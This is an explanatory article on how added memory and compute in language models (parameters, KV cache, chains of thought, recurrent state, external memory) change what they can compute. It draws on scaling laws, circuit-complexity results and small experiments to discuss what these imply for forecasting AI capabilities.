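# How more memory and compute change what AI models can reason about, and what this means for forecasting

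## What are memory and compute in a language model?

A large language model is a computer program that predicts the next piece of a text from the pieces before it. Since 2020, developers have made these models more capable largely by enlarging them, which can mean more stored numbers, a longer input, longer written reasoning, or notes and databases that the program can search. Each of these changes adds memory, which is the information the model can draw on when it produces the next piece of text. Each also changes the compute, which is the number of arithmetic operations used to produce that piece. Memory and compute can grow at different rates and help with different tasks, so a forecast of AI capabilities has to start from which of them is growing, and where.

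Language models process text as *tokens*, which are words or fragments of words. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, estimates that the first Harry Potter novel, which has around 75,000 words, is about 100,000 tokens long. A model's *parameters* are the numbers it learns in training, which hold its lasting knowledge and skills. During *training*, an algorithm runs the model over a very large body of text and repeatedly adjusts the parameters so that the model gives a higher probability to the token that comes next. *Inference* is the use of the finished model to turn an input into an output, one token at a time, while the parameters stay fixed.

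Most current models are transformers or close variants, which stack dozens of layers. Each layer receives a vector (a list of numbers) for each token and outputs a revised one. In the first step, *attention*, the layer computes three new vectors from each token's vector: a query, a key and a value. It compares the current token's query with the keys of that token and all earlier ones, turns the similarities into weights, and adds up the values in proportion to those weights. This allows the vector for a pronoun late in a contract to include information about the name in the opening clause. The layer runs several of these comparisons, called attention heads, in parallel. A feed-forward stage then transforms each token's vector separately. After the last layer, the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. The software picks one, adds it to the text, and repeats the process.

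### Five places where a model holds information

| Place | What writes to it | How long it lasts | What it costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters | The training process | Until the developer retrains or replaces the model | Storage for every parameter, and arithmetic for every active one at each token |
| Context window, with its KV cache | Users, tools and the model itself | One session | Storage that grows with each token, and attention over all of it |
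| Chain of thought | The model | Usually until the answer is finished | A full pass through the model for each token, plus space in the KV cache |
| State of recurrent layers | Those layers, at every token | One session, with older contents fading | A fixed amount of storage, whatever the length of the text |
| External memory | The model, users or developers | Until someone deletes it | Cheap storage, a search, and context tokens for whatever the model reads back |

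The parameters of a 70-billion-parameter model alone take up 140 GB of memory at the common precision of two bytes each. What a user types doesn't change these parameters, and current systems retain little from one conversation to the next. Epoch AI therefore counts the lack of continual learning, the lasting acquisition of knowledge and skill after deployment, among the biggest bottlenecks to their practical use.

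What a user types goes into the context window, whose size is the largest number of tokens a model can take into account at once. The model could recompute the keys and values of the whole text each time it adds a token, but this would waste a great deal of work. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) describes the usual remedy. For a new token, each layer computes one new set of queries, keys and values, appends the keys and values to a store, and compares the queries with all the keys already there. That store is the KV cache. In the cost model of Erdil (2025), in *Inference economics of language models*, its size in bytes for one user comes to

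2 × layers × key-value heads × head dimension × bytes per value × tokens

where the 2 stands for one key and one value, and the head dimension is the length of each of those vectors.

The 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3, an open model from Meta, makes a convenient example. It has 80 layers and 8 key-value heads, as *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) records, and *Parallelization Strategies for Dense LLM Deployment* (2026) gives its head dimension as 128. At two bytes per value, one token takes 2 × 80 × 8 × 128 × 2 = 327,680 bytes, or about 0.33 MB. A million tokens would take 328 GB. That is more than twice the size of the model, and it serves a single conversation. (Llama 3.1 stops at 128,000 tokens, which come to about 42 GB.)

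The figure would be eight times as large if Meta had not made each group of eight attention heads, out of 64, share one set of keys and values. Newer designs save far more. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) reports that, at a million tokens, the cache of the Chinese developer DeepSeek's own models is about 2% of the size of the cache in a baseline with the same head settings and precision as this example. The formula holds for plain attention, so applying it to future models will probably overstate the memory they need.

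A chain of thought, the intermediate text that a model writes before its answer, fills the cache at the same rate as any other text in the context window, but the model has to generate each of its tokens in a separate pass. Ten thousand tokens of reasoning from the Llama model occupy 3.3 GB of cache and take at least 1.4 × 10¹⁵ operations. Unlike extra input, the extra passes also let the model feed an intermediate result back into its first layer. Within a single pass, only the remaining layers can use that result, but once the model has written it as a token, the next pass can start from it.

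Recurrent layers avoid the growing cache altogether. They keep a table of fixed size and revise it at each token. Alibaba's Qwen team uses one such design, Gated DeltaNet, in *On the Design of Qwen3.8-Next Architecture* (2026). The state of each head is a matrix S, and for every token the layer updates it as follows:

eₜ = vₜ − (αₜSₜ₋₁)ᵀkₜ

Sₜ = αₜSₜ₋₁ + βₜkₜeₜᵀ

First the layer shrinks the whole matrix by a factor α between 0 and 1, so that old contents fade. It then looks up the value that the matrix currently returns for the token's key k, takes the difference e between that and the token's actual value v, and writes back a fraction β of the correction. When a key recurs, the layer therefore revises the old entry instead of adding a second one. The matrix takes up the same amount of memory after a million tokens as after a thousand, but exact recall suffers. The Qwen team considers it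 difficult for any finite state to retrieve individual tokens as well as full attention does, so it keeps attention in one of every four layers. In a trial with models of 25 billion parameters, this hybrid averaged 53.8 over nine benchmarks, against 49.9 for a model with attention in every layer. None of the nine tests recall over long documents, where one would expect a fixed-size state to struggle.

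External memory consists of files, notes or databases outside the model that it can write to and search. Its capacity is hardly a constraint, and its contents persist between sessions. But a model computes only on what is in its context window, so it has to load a stored note into the window before using it. The note's tokens then take as much compute as any others, and the model can't use a note that its search misses. Models need external memory because even a large window can fill quickly. Epoch AI estimates, in another calculation, that a million-token window covers about half an hour of an AI system's work at a computer if the system records that work as two screenshots a second, at 250 tokens each.

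### What one token costs to compute

The arithmetic for one token has a parameter term and an attention term. Every active parameter (one that the model uses for the token in question) takes part in one multiplication and one addition, so the parameter term is about 2 × active parameters. Erdil gives the attention term as

4 × layers × model width × context length

where the width is the length of the vector that passes from layer to layer. (Strictly, the formula has the number of heads times the head dimension in that place; in Llama 3 the two are equal.) The 4 comes from a multiplication and an addition for each number in the comparison of queries with keys, and the same again in the weighted sum of the values.

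The Llama model uses all its parameters for every token, so its parameter term is 140 billion operations. With 80 layers and a width of 8,192, its attention term is 2.6 million operations for each token of context. The two terms are equal at about 53,000 tokens of context. At 1,000 tokens, attention adds less than 2% to the parameter term, but at a million it would be about 19 times as large. The common practice of estimating a model's compute from its parameters alone is therefore reasonable for short texts but gives far too low a figure for long ones.

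Older sources sometimes give a smaller attention term. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) uses a coefficient of 2, which fits the average token in a training text because that token has only half the window before it. With this coefficient, the crossing comes at about 107,000 tokens. The paper also gives the usual estimate for training, which is about 6 operations per parameter per training token, because the backward pass, which works out how to adjust the parameters, takes about twice the arithmetic of the forward pass.

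Llama 3 is a *dense* model, which means all its parameters are active for every token. A *mixture-of-experts* model divides the feed-forward stage into many blocks called experts, and a small router picks a few of them for each token. If the model stores s times as many experts as it uses for each token, its active parameters are all those in the attention stage and the output layer, plus 1/s of those in the feed-forward stage. *On the Design of Qwen3.8-Next Architecture* describes Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, which has 125 billion parameters in this form and activates 6 billion of them per token. Qwen3.8-Flash-Next stores nearly twice as many parameters as the Llama model but does less than a tenth as much parameter arithmetic per token.

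Activating only some experts for each token reduces arithmetic but not storage, because different tokens use different experts and a provider serves many users together. If one expert in s is active for each token and the router picks experts at random, as Erdil assumes, a batch of b tokens uses a share 1 − (1 − 1/s)ᵇ of the experts. With one expert in 16 active and a batch of 64 tokens, one per user, that share is 98%, so the hardware has to hold and read practically the whole model. Reducing parameter arithmetic also means that attention arithmetic catches up with it at a shorter context length. *Kinetics* (2025) estimates that recent designs with many small experts reduce parameter arithmetic by a factor of 10 to 20. If the Llama model reduced it by a factor of ten and kept its attention unchanged, the two terms would be equal at about 5,300 tokens.

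Parameter counts, stored or active, are a poor guide to ability across generations of models. DeepSeek's V4-Pro activates 49 billion parameters per token. Its successor, described in *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), activates 8 or 16 billion, but the two base models performed about equally well in DeepSeek's own tests.

### What the scaling laws predict

The best-known attempt to relate a model's size to its performance uses *pre-training loss*, the model's average error in predicting the next token of text. This is the average negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the correct token, so lower is better. Kaplan and colleagues trained models of up to 1.5 billion parameters and found that loss falls as a power law. When neither data nor training time is the limit, doubling the parameters multiplies the loss by 0.95. A formula like this, fitted to smaller training runs, is called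 a *scaling law*. Theirs implied that developers with more compute should use most of it to train a bigger model and only a little to train on more text.

Two years later Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, overturned that advice. They trained over 400 models and fitted the loss to

L = E + A / Nᵅ + B / Dᵝ

with N for parameters and D for training tokens. E is the loss that would remain for a perfect predictor, because text is not fully predictable. The A term is the penalty for a finite model, the B term the penalty for finite data. The best use of a budget, they concluded, is to raise N and D in equal proportion. They tested this with Chinchilla, a model of 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion training tokens, against Gopher, which had 280 billion parameters, 300 billion tokens and about the same training compute. Chinchilla won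 on a large range of tasks.

Their published constants contained an error. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, reconstructed the data from a figure and estimated E = 1.817, A = 482, α = 0.348, B = 2,085 and β = 0.366. These values imply about 20 training tokens per parameter, which is the ratio Chinchilla had. With them, Gopher's expected loss is 1.817 + 0.050 + 0.132 = 2.00, and Chinchilla's is 1.817 + 0.081 + 0.075 = 1.97. A model of unlimited size trained on Gopher's data would still have an expected loss of 1.95, because adding parameters doesn't reduce the data term.

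Few developers now follow the 20 to 1 ratio. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) points out that it minimises only the training loss for a fixed training budget, and that a developer who wants a model that is cheap to run will train a smaller one for much longer.

The law predicts a model's loss, but not whether the model can prove a lemma or find a bug, because loss averages over every token and most tokens have nothing to do with any one skill. Suppose one token in 10,000 depends on carrying a digit correctly, and learning to do so cuts the loss on that token from 3 to 0.5. The average loss falls by 0.00025, too little to notice on a loss curve, while the score on an addition test might rise from zero to nearly full marks. The Gopher comparison is somewhat similar, in that a difference of 0.03 in expected loss went with a gain of more than 7 points on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in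 dozens of subjects.

A model's ability on a task often doesn't follow its loss closely enough to extrapolate. In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study and found smooth, predictable improvement in 18 of them, or 39%. On the others, performance jumped, fluctuated, fell or showed no trend. Changing the text used to measure loss could also reverse which of two training sets looked better.

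*Small-Scale Experiments* (Lourie, Cho and colleagues, 2026) relies on more favourable evidence that models with the same loss have the same abilities if they learned from the same data, even across sizes and architectures. Both findings can hold, because loss may rank models well within one family without showing in advance the level at which a particular task becomes possible. Even the ranking looks rough when models have similar losses, though. *On the Design of Qwen3.8-Next Architecture* reports two versions of a change to how layers pass information to one another. The first lowered the loss by 0.021 and raised the average benchmark score by 1.6 points, while a refinement lowered the loss by only another 0.002 and raised the score by 2.0 points. Some of that may be noise between training runs. Forecasters should still treat a loss curve as evidence about general progress, but use other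 evidence to predict when a specific ability will appear.

### What an expansion may add

Expansions of memory and compute can be grouped by what they supply. More parameters let a model store more facts, given enough training data to fill them. Lookup memory, a large table of learned vectors that the model reads by address, is meant to provide a similar gain with almost no arithmetic. A longer context window lets the model work with more material at once. A longer chain of thought adds serial steps, which are computations that must happen in order because each needs the result of the last. External memory can supply facts or material once the model has read them back.

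To check a company's tax return, a model needs the tax code, which may be stored in its parameters, and the company's invoices, which have to be in its context window. It also has to work through several hundred lines in which each figure depends on the one above. Adding parameters won't supply a missing invoice, and the model still has to do the calculation even if every invoice fits in the window.

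## What can a model compute with more memory that it could not compute before?

Suppose five balls lie in five numbered boxes, ball 1 in box 1 and so on, and a text lists a long series of swaps. The first three exchange the contents of boxes 1 and 3, then of boxes 3 and 5, then of boxes 4 and 2, which leaves ball 5 in box 3. *The Illusion of State in State-Space Models* (Merrill, Petty and Sabharwal, 2024) uses a puzzle of this kind to study what language models can compute. Solving it takes almost no memory, because five balls have only 120 possible orders and 7 bits can record the current one. But each swap acts on the result of the one before, so the puzzle takes many steps. Tracking the moves in a chess game, the variables in a program or the owners of objects in a story can pose the same problem.

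The theory concerns whether a model of a given design, with the best possible parameters, could solve such a puzzle for a series of any length. Some ways of adding memory make this possible, while others add storage or room for parallel work without making the puzzle any easier.

### What one pass can compute

A single pass through the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 has 80 rounds of attention, one per layer, whether the text has ten swaps or ten thousand. A longer text means more parallel work in each round, but not more rounds.

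TC⁰ is the class of yes-or-no problems that circuits can solve with a fixed number of layers of gates, however long the input is. The number of gates can grow no faster than some fixed power of the input length. Each gate computes an AND, an OR or a NOT, or checks whether at least a certain number of its inputs are 1. These circuits can add up a long list of numbers in a fixed number of layers, and a transformer layer consists mostly of weighted sums, which is roughly why transformers of fixed depth fit inside TC⁰. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026), an overview, reports that essentially all known results on transformers without a chain of thought place them in TC⁰.

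Some tracking problems are easy for such a circuit. It can work out whether a light is on after a thousand flips of its switch by counting the flips and checking whether the total is odd, because their order doesn't matter. Order does matter in the ball puzzle, but fixed-depth circuits can still solve it for four balls or fewer. Barrington proved in 1989 that the puzzle with five balls is as hard as any problem in a class called NC¹, which contains the problems that circuits of two-input gates can solve if the number of layers may grow with the logarithm of the input length. Most theorists believe that NC¹ is larger than TC⁰, though nobody has proved it. If they are right, no transformer of fixed depth can solve the five-ball puzzle at every length. This result also assumes that the model's numbers have a precision of at most a constant times log n bits, where n is the length of the input.

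The theorem rules out a single model that works at all lengths, but not a large model that works at every length anyone is likely to try. This is because a model doesn't have to apply the swaps one by one. It can combine swaps 1 and 2 into a single rearrangement with the same effect, and at the same time combine swaps 3 and 4, and so on. A thousand swaps become 500 rearrangements, then 250, and after ten rounds only one is left. A million swaps take 20 rounds. If each round took four layers, an 80-layer model would have enough depth for a million swaps.

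Merrill and colleagues proved that two well-known recurrent designs, S4 and Mamba, also fall inside TC⁰, even though they update a state at every token. S4 multiplies its state by the same matrix at every token, and Mamba by a matrix that only rescales each entry separately. A fixed-depth circuit can compute a long product of either kind of matrix directly, so the recurrence adds no real serial steps. An older type of recurrent network, which applies a nonlinear function at each update, can solve the ball puzzle with one layer, as can a variant of S4 in which each token selects its own full matrix. Gated DeltaNet, the design in Alibaba's recent models, multiplies its old state by α(I − βkkᵀ), where I is the identity matrix. That factor changes with the token and does more than rescale entries, so the proof doesn't cover Gated DeltaNet.

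### Written steps, blank tokens and repeated layers

*The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2023) shows what a model gains from writing intermediate tokens. *Exact Expressive Power of Transformers with Padding* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2025) does the same for two alternatives: appending blank tokens to the input, and running a block of layers repeatedly before the model answers.

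| What a fixed-depth transformer may add, on an input of n tokens | What it can then compute | Five balls, n swaps |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Only problems in TC⁰ | No, if NC¹ is larger than TC⁰ |
| Blank tokens, up to any fixed power of n | Exactly TC⁰ | No, if NC¹ is larger than TC⁰ |
| Blank tokens, and about log n repeats of a block of layers | Exactly TC¹, which is like TC⁰ but with depth that grows as log n | Yes |
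| About log n written tokens | Only problems that need about log n bits of working memory | No known method |
| About n written tokens | Everything a finite automaton can do, and at most what a Turing machine can do in roughly n² steps | Yes |
| Written tokens, up to any fixed power of n | Exactly P | Yes |

A *finite automaton* is a machine with a fixed number of states that reads its input once and changes state at each symbol. The ball puzzle is an automaton with 120 states. A *Turing machine* adds an unlimited tape, which it reads and writes one symbol at a time. P is the class of problems an ordinary computer can solve in a number of steps no larger than some fixed power of the input length.

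A logarithmic number of written tokens would be about ten for a thousand swaps, and Merrill and Sabharwal couldn't identify any concrete problem where so short a chain helps. With a linear number, the model can write down the new order of the balls after each swap, so each pass only has to find the last order and the next swap and combine them. About n² tokens are enough to decide whether a route exists between two points in a network of one-way links, and larger powers of n are enough for tasks such as solving systems of linear equations. Merrill and Sabharwal acknowledge that running so many passes through a large model is probably impractical.

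In the proof, a transformer imitates a Turing machine by writing one token per step. Each token records the symbol the machine writes, its movement along the tape and its new state. To take the next step, the model adds up all past movements to get the current position on the tape, then looks for the token that records the most recent write at that position.

That search has to match two numbers exactly, which ordinary attention does badly. The solution represents a number x by the vector (x, 1, −x, −1), scaled to length 1. The dot product of two such vectors is exactly 1 if the numbers are equal and less than 1 otherwise. For positions 417 and 418, the product is less than 2 parts in 100 billion below 1, a difference too small to show up in the 16-bit numbers common in real models. The construction shows that suitable parameters exist in an idealised model, but if real models do something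 similar, they must do it in another way.

The idealisation consists of four assumptions. Precision grows with the logarithm of the total number of tokens. Attention is *saturated*, meaning each head divides its weight equally among the best-matching tokens and gives none to the rest. A token can attend to earlier tokens but not to itself. Each layer can select part of a vector before normalising it. Merrill and Sabharwal need the last three assumptions only to show what a chain of thought makes possible, and their upper limits hold without those three.

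Le, Pavan and Vinodchandran (2026) proved in *A Tight Hierarchy for Chain of Thought* that models can keep solving more problems as their token budgets grow. For any reasonable budget r(n) of at least n tokens and any ε above zero, raising the budget to r(n)^(1 + ε) allows strictly more problems to be solved. They start from a classical theorem that Turing machines can solve more problems with more time. Since Turing machines and chains of thought can simulate each other with moderate overhead, this already separates a budget of t tokens from one of t⁹. To narrow the gap, they assume that two much closer budgets are equally powerful. By lengthening inputs with filler symbols, they show that the equality would then also hold for ever larger budgets, until it contradicted the separation between t and t⁹.

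Unlike the claim about five balls, this theorem doesn't depend on an unproven conjecture, though it makes similar assumptions about precision and attention. It has little practical significance, because it compares rates of growth and ignores constant factors. With n = 10,000 and ε = 0.01, for example, the larger budget is about 11,000 tokens, but the theorem doesn't imply that 10% more reasoning lets a model solve something new at that length. Its proof also doesn't supply a natural problem that needs the extra tokens.

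Blank tokens instead let a model do more computation in parallel. To check whether any three numbers in a list of 100 add up to zero, a model could append a million blank tokens, one for each ordered choice of three. Each blank token retrieves its three numbers through attention and checks their sum, all at the same time, and a later layer checks whether any of the sums is zero. A list of ten would need the same number of layers. Merrill and Sabharwal use this approach to show that blank tokens let a transformer solve every problem in TC⁰. Earlier work had shown only that a transformer with blank tokens could solve nothing outside that class. Extra blank tokens don't help with the balls, because one token can build on another's result only in a later layer, and blank tokens don't add layers.

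Repeating a block of layers adds serial steps without adding parameters. With about log n repeats, a model can combine swaps in pairs until one rearrangement is left. A thousand swaps then take about ten repeats, whereas working through them step by step takes a thousand written tokens. If the number of repeats can grow as any fixed power of log n, the model can solve exactly the problems in NC, the class of problems that parallel computers can solve quickly. Theorists generally believe that P is larger than NC, so a long chain of thought should still be more powerful, although the model has to write it one token at a time.

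These results again assume saturated attention, logarithmic precision and the same freedom to select part of a vector before normalising. A real model can come close to saturated attention at a given length, but the approximation breaks down on longer inputs. Svete, Merrill and colleagues (2026) found in *Revisiting Padded Transformer Expressivity* that many of these assumptions are unnecessary. With enough blank tokens, models with ordinary attention have the same power, whatever the width of their vectors, as long as each vector has enough bits to tell the positions apart. (They allow a separate model for each input length, if a simple program can construct them all.) Depth and precision still matter. With a fixed number of bits per value, the power of a fixed-depth model drops to AC⁰, which is TC⁰ without the counting gates. Real models use a fixed number of bits, so AC⁰ is arguably the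 more literal description. But log₂ n is only about 20 for a million tokens, which isn't far above the 16 bits that many models use.

### The limit of a fixed-size state

A memory of s bits can take at most 2ˢ different values. If there are more possible inputs than that, at least two of them must leave the memory in the same state, and from then on the model has to treat them alike, so it can't repeat both correctly. With a vocabulary of about 130,000 tokens, an arbitrary text carries 17 bits per token. A model that can reproduce any text of n tokens from its state therefore needs at least 17n bits, and no state of fixed size is enough for every n.

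Jelassi, Brandfonbrener and colleagues (2024) proved in *Repeat After Me* that this limit applies to all models with a fixed-size state, whereas a two-layer transformer can copy strings of exponential length. The transformer avoids the limit because its KV cache grows with the text. Among the pretrained models they compared, transformers were much better than fixed-state models at copying and retrieving information from their context.

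That gap probably arises because the trained models use only a small part of their capacity. The counting argument alone probably doesn't explain it. A million tokens carry 17 million bits, and a recurrent layer with 32 heads, each with a 128 × 128 matrix of 16-bit numbers, holds 8.4 million, so three such layers could hold the whole text. A fixed state is enough for the ball puzzle, which needs only 7 bits. Attention is good at recalling exact details, and the right form of recurrence is good at keeping a running result, which is one reason to combine them in a single model.

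### External memory and universality

The same bound applies to a whole language model with a context window of fixed size. Only finitely many texts fit in the window, so the model is formally a finite automaton. This limit does not apply in the theorems about written tokens, which assume that the window can always hold the entire chain.

*Memory Augmented Large Language Models are Computationally Universal* (Schuurmans, 2023) removed the limit with external memory instead. Schuurmans connected Flan-U-PaLM, a Google model with 540 billion parameters, to a dictionary that stores text under names. A short program fetches the next instruction from the dictionary, fills in any stored values it refers to, and sends the result to the model as a prompt. The program then searches the model's output for assignments, saves them in the dictionary, and starts again. Schuurmans wrote prompts that make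 this system imitate a particular Turing machine with 15 states and two symbols. That machine is *universal*, meaning it can run any program written on its tape in the right code.

Schuurmans's proof is a check of 29 cases. The machine has two symbols and 15 states, which make 30 combinations, but in one state it does the same thing for either symbol. Schuurmans didn't retrain the model. For each case, he ran it without randomness and confirmed that it gave the right output. If every step is correct, so is any sequence of steps.

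One could object that the small program around the model performs some of the computation. Schuurmans had restricted the program to operations that a finite automaton could perform. *Autoregressive Large Language Models are Computationally Universal* (2024) still treats it as a weakness of the result, and argues that a model doesn't need it because generating text token by token is enough for universal computation.

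Universality predicts very little about what a model will do in practice. In Schuurmans's system, the model contributes a table with 29 entries, which a few lines of ordinary code could replace. All the difficulty of a task is in the program on the tape, which someone else has to write. Some other models failed, and even this one couldn't reliably follow "if, then, else" instructions, so Schuurmans used only "if, then".

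A useful task has far more than 29 cases, too many to check in advance. If a model gets 99.9% of its steps right, its errors are independent and it never corrects them, it will complete 10,000 steps without a mistake about once in 22,000 attempts. Agents that keep notes in files have the same kind of memory as Schuurmans's system, and their success also depends on choosing the right steps and making few mistakes. A model from 2022 was already universal in this sense, so universality can't explain what models have learned to do since.

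### An experiment with cellular automata

The theorems concern what a model could do with the best possible parameters. *Beyond Memorization* (Rodkin, Orel and colleagues, 2026) tests what small models learn when a task needs a known number of serial steps. The tasks use cellular automata, rows of cells that each hold a 0 or a 1. At every step, a hidden rule sets each cell's new value from its old value and those of the two neighbours on each side. These five cells can have 32 patterns, so there are 2³², or about 4.3 billion, possible rules.

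Each model received ten successive rows of 20 cells and had to predict the row one to four steps later, without being given the rows in between. An answer counted as correct only if all 20 cells were right. The training set had 950,000 examples and the test set had 100,000. The two sets shared no rules, so a model couldn't succeed by memorising rules.

A transformer with four layers predicted the next row with an accuracy of 0.95. Its accuracy fell to 0.40 at two steps and below 0.25 at three and four. Some of the remaining accuracy may come from easy cases, because certain rules soon lead to rows that repeat. When the researchers supplied the rule along with the rows, accuracy at two to four steps was about the same, which suggests that the drop didn't come from errors in inferring the rule. The model could infer a rule and apply it once, but it couldn't reliably apply it several times within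 one pass.

*Beyond Memorization* also compares several ways of enlarging the model or its computation:

| Change | Effect on prediction |
|---|---|
| Wider vectors | Marginal gains at every distance |
| More layers | Three-step accuracy rises up to about 12 layers; four-step accuracy is still poor at 16 |
| Recurrent designs (LSTM and Mamba) | Good at one step, but fail beyond it |
| Transformer with a memory that it passes between segments of the input | Reaches two steps |
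| Adaptive computation time, where a layer may run up to four times | Helps the plain transformer at two steps, but not at three or four |
| Reinforcement learning with written reasoning, rewarded only for the final answer | Reaches three steps |
| Chain of thought, trained on the correct intermediate rows | Above 90% at up to four steps |

These results fit the theory fairly well. Extra width, which adds storage and parallel work within each layer, barely helped. Adding layers and repeating layers both add serial steps, and each helped up to a point. The largest gain came from writing the intermediate rows, which turns a four-step problem into four one-step problems. Adapting the amount of computation seems to matter less than adding more of it, since a version that always ran each layer three times did about as well in the basic task.

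The result for LSTM, an older recurrent network, is harder to explain by the number of serial steps alone. An LSTM updates its state at every token, so in principle it takes more serial steps than any other design in the comparison. In a separate test on products of group elements, the general form of the ball puzzle, one LSTM layer was enough, while the transformer and Mamba needed more layers for longer sequences. The cellular automata require more storage, because the state has to hold a 32-bit rule as well as the current row. The researchers suspect that the LSTM's state was the bottleneck, but they didn't test this directly.

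Large language models were also given the task, as a story about friends who raise their hands according to a hidden rule. With seven friends and a simple rule, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored about 0.72 at one step and 0.69 at four. This small decline suggests that the model, which reasons in writing, could chain the steps and lost most of its points working out the rule. With 20 friends and a wider rule, no model scored above 10%. These models date from 2025 or earlier, so their scores are no guide to current systems. The small-model results should stay relevant longer because they compare designs under equal conditions. However, they come from an artificial task with exact rules and no missing information.

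### What training finds

A theorem that a model can represent a solution means that suitable parameters exist, but not that training would find them. Upper limits do apply to trained models, because if no choice of parameters solves a problem, no amount of training will help.

Merrill and colleagues found this gap when they trained models on rearrangements of five objects and, for comparison, on another set of 60 operations. Order matters in both, but a circuit of fixed depth can handle the comparison set. The transformers still needed more layers as the sequences grew, for both sets. The experiment doesn't show whether transformers can't express such a circuit, perhaps because without blank tokens they cover only part of TC⁰, or whether they can but training doesn't find it.

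Rodkin and colleagues took a four-layer transformer that could already predict a cellular automaton one step ahead and trained it further on longer predictions. Ordinary fine-tuning on the correct answers didn't teach it to apply the rule repeatedly. With reinforcement learning and room to write tokens before answering, the same network predicted three steps ahead without being shown any correct intermediate rows. It passed 90% accuracy at four steps only when trained on those rows. Writing tokens made the longer predictions possible, but how far ahead the model could predict depended on what it had been trained to write.

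## Does adding stored parameters improve reasoning or only knowledge?

A developer can add stored parameters to a model without increasing the arithmetic it does per token, either by adding experts to a mixture-of-experts model or by attaching a lookup memory. If reasoning depends mainly on serial steps, the larger model should recall more facts but reason about as well as before. Experiments quite consistently find better recall, but their results on reasoning are mixed. Extra parameters have sometimes improved reasoning, usually up to a limit, and in one large set of experiments they made it worse once the model had too many parameters for its training text.

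### Storage and recall

Memorising a phone book requires little besides recall. In *Mixture of Parrots*, Jelassi, Mohri and colleagues (2024) trained small dense and mixture-of-experts models on lists of invented five-letter names with eight-digit numbers. They found the largest phone book from which each model could give at least 90% of the numbers correctly. That size depended on the model's total number of parameters, however few were active. One mixture-of-experts model with 42 million active parameters did better than a dense model with ten times as many. The routers had apparently learned to send each name to the experts that held its number.

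A theorem in the same paper explains why this is possible. Suppose a model has to memorise an arbitrary yes-or-no label for each of n random sequences. There are 2ⁿ ways to label them, so a dense model needs about n parameters, all of them active. A mixture-of-experts model also needs about n parameters in total, but it can divide the sequences among its experts. With the right number of experts, it uses only about √(nm) parameters at a time, where m is the width of its vectors. Ignoring constants and logarithmic factors, a million sequences and a width of 100 would require 10,000 active parameters instead of a million.

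The pattern also held for real facts. Jelassi and colleagues trained 20-layer models on about 65 billion tokens that included Wikipedia, then tested them on five sets of factual questions, including TriviaQA, which the models had to answer without consulting any documents. Models with equal total parameters scored about the same, whatever share of them was active.

If storage is what limits recall, extra arithmetic alone shouldn't improve it. *The 4th Dimension for Scaling Model Size* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested this by running a model's layers two or three times with the same parameters. The models had 5 to 20 million parameters and were trained to memorise 640,000 random tokens, each drawn from 50,257 possibilities. Each token carries 15.6 bits, so the sequence carries about 10 million bits. Repeating the layers barely changed how many bits the models memorised.

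Their measure isn't ideal, because it measures how confident a model's predictions are rather than whether they are right. The larger models may also have had more capacity than they needed. At 2 bits per parameter, a rate that Zhu and colleagues take from earlier work, a model with 20 million parameters could have stored four times as much information as the sequence contained. The result for the smallest model is therefore more informative, and it is consistent with the phone book results.

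### Reasoning with more storage or more arithmetic

Jelassi and colleagues tested reasoning using routes through networks. Their theorem covers a very simple case, which is deciding from a list of links whether one can get from a fixed start to a fixed destination in exactly two steps. A one-layer transformer uses attention to gather the list into vectors, then passes them to its feed-forward stage. If the vectors are too narrow, they can't carry enough information about both the links that leave the start and the links that reach the destination. The experts in the feed-forward stage work only on these vectors, so no number of experts can recover the missing information.

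A dense model can solve this problem if it is as wide as the number of points in the network. A model with K experts and the same total number of parameters has to be narrower by a factor of √K. Once K exceeds roughly (log N)², where N is the length of the input, the model is too narrow to solve it. But the theorem covers only models with one layer. Real models have dozens, and later layers can gather information that an earlier layer did not.

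The experiments used deeper, 12-layer models and a harder task, finding the shortest path between two points in a network. The models were trained on a million networks of 50 points and tested on new ones. Adding experts didn't consistently help, while making a dense model wider did. On benchmarks of commonsense and mathematics, mixture-of-experts models scored below dense models with the same total parameters. That comparison favours the dense models because they do much more arithmetic per token, but the gains from adding experts also levelled off when active parameters stayed fixed.

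Zhu and colleagues made the opposite change, adding computation but no stored parameters. They trained models on synthetic word problems in which each quantity depends on others, such as the number of backpacks in a series of classrooms. Each test problem took 15 operations, with all sums taken modulo 23 to keep the numbers small. A four-layer model with 50 million parameters solved 46.3% of them. Running the same four layers twice in every pass, a method the researchers call *virtual logical depth*, raised accuracy to 62.05%.

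This fits the theory that repeating layers adds serial steps. The improvement took roughly twice the arithmetic for each token, because the model ran through its layers a second time. The models also wrote out their solutions step by step, so the extra depth must have helped them get individual steps right or choose the next one. The model was so small and the problems so regular that the size of the gain doesn't indicate how much a frontier model would improve. But the experiment does separate reasoning from storage, because repeating the layers improved reasoning by nearly 16 points without adding parameters, and added almost no storage in the memorisation test.

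### Too many parameters for the training text

The amount of training text matters too, and the best balance between text and model size for a given compute budget may differ between skills. Roberts, Chatterji and colleagues (2025) looked for that balance at nine budgets in *Compute Optimal Scaling of Skills*, using models of 40 million to 8 billion parameters. For each budget, they found the model size with the lowest loss on the correct answers to a set of test questions.

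Questions about facts were *capacity-hungry*, meaning they favoured larger models trained on less text, while code was *data-hungry*, favouring smaller models trained on more text. One possible reason was that the training mix had nearly three times as much factual text as code. To test this, Roberts and colleagues varied the share of each from less than a quarter to more than four-fifths at the smallest compute budget. Increasing either share raised the best model size for that skill, but when the shares were equal, the best model for facts was still larger than the best model for code.

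They suggest this is because facts are harder to compress. A model that has learned how a loop works can use that knowledge in any program, but it can't work out the date of a battle from the dates of other battles. The study uses code as a stand-in for reasoning, which is debatable because programming also requires a lot of memorised detail. Its larger models also need more compute to run, so the study can't separate the effect of storing more parameters from the effect of doing more arithmetic.

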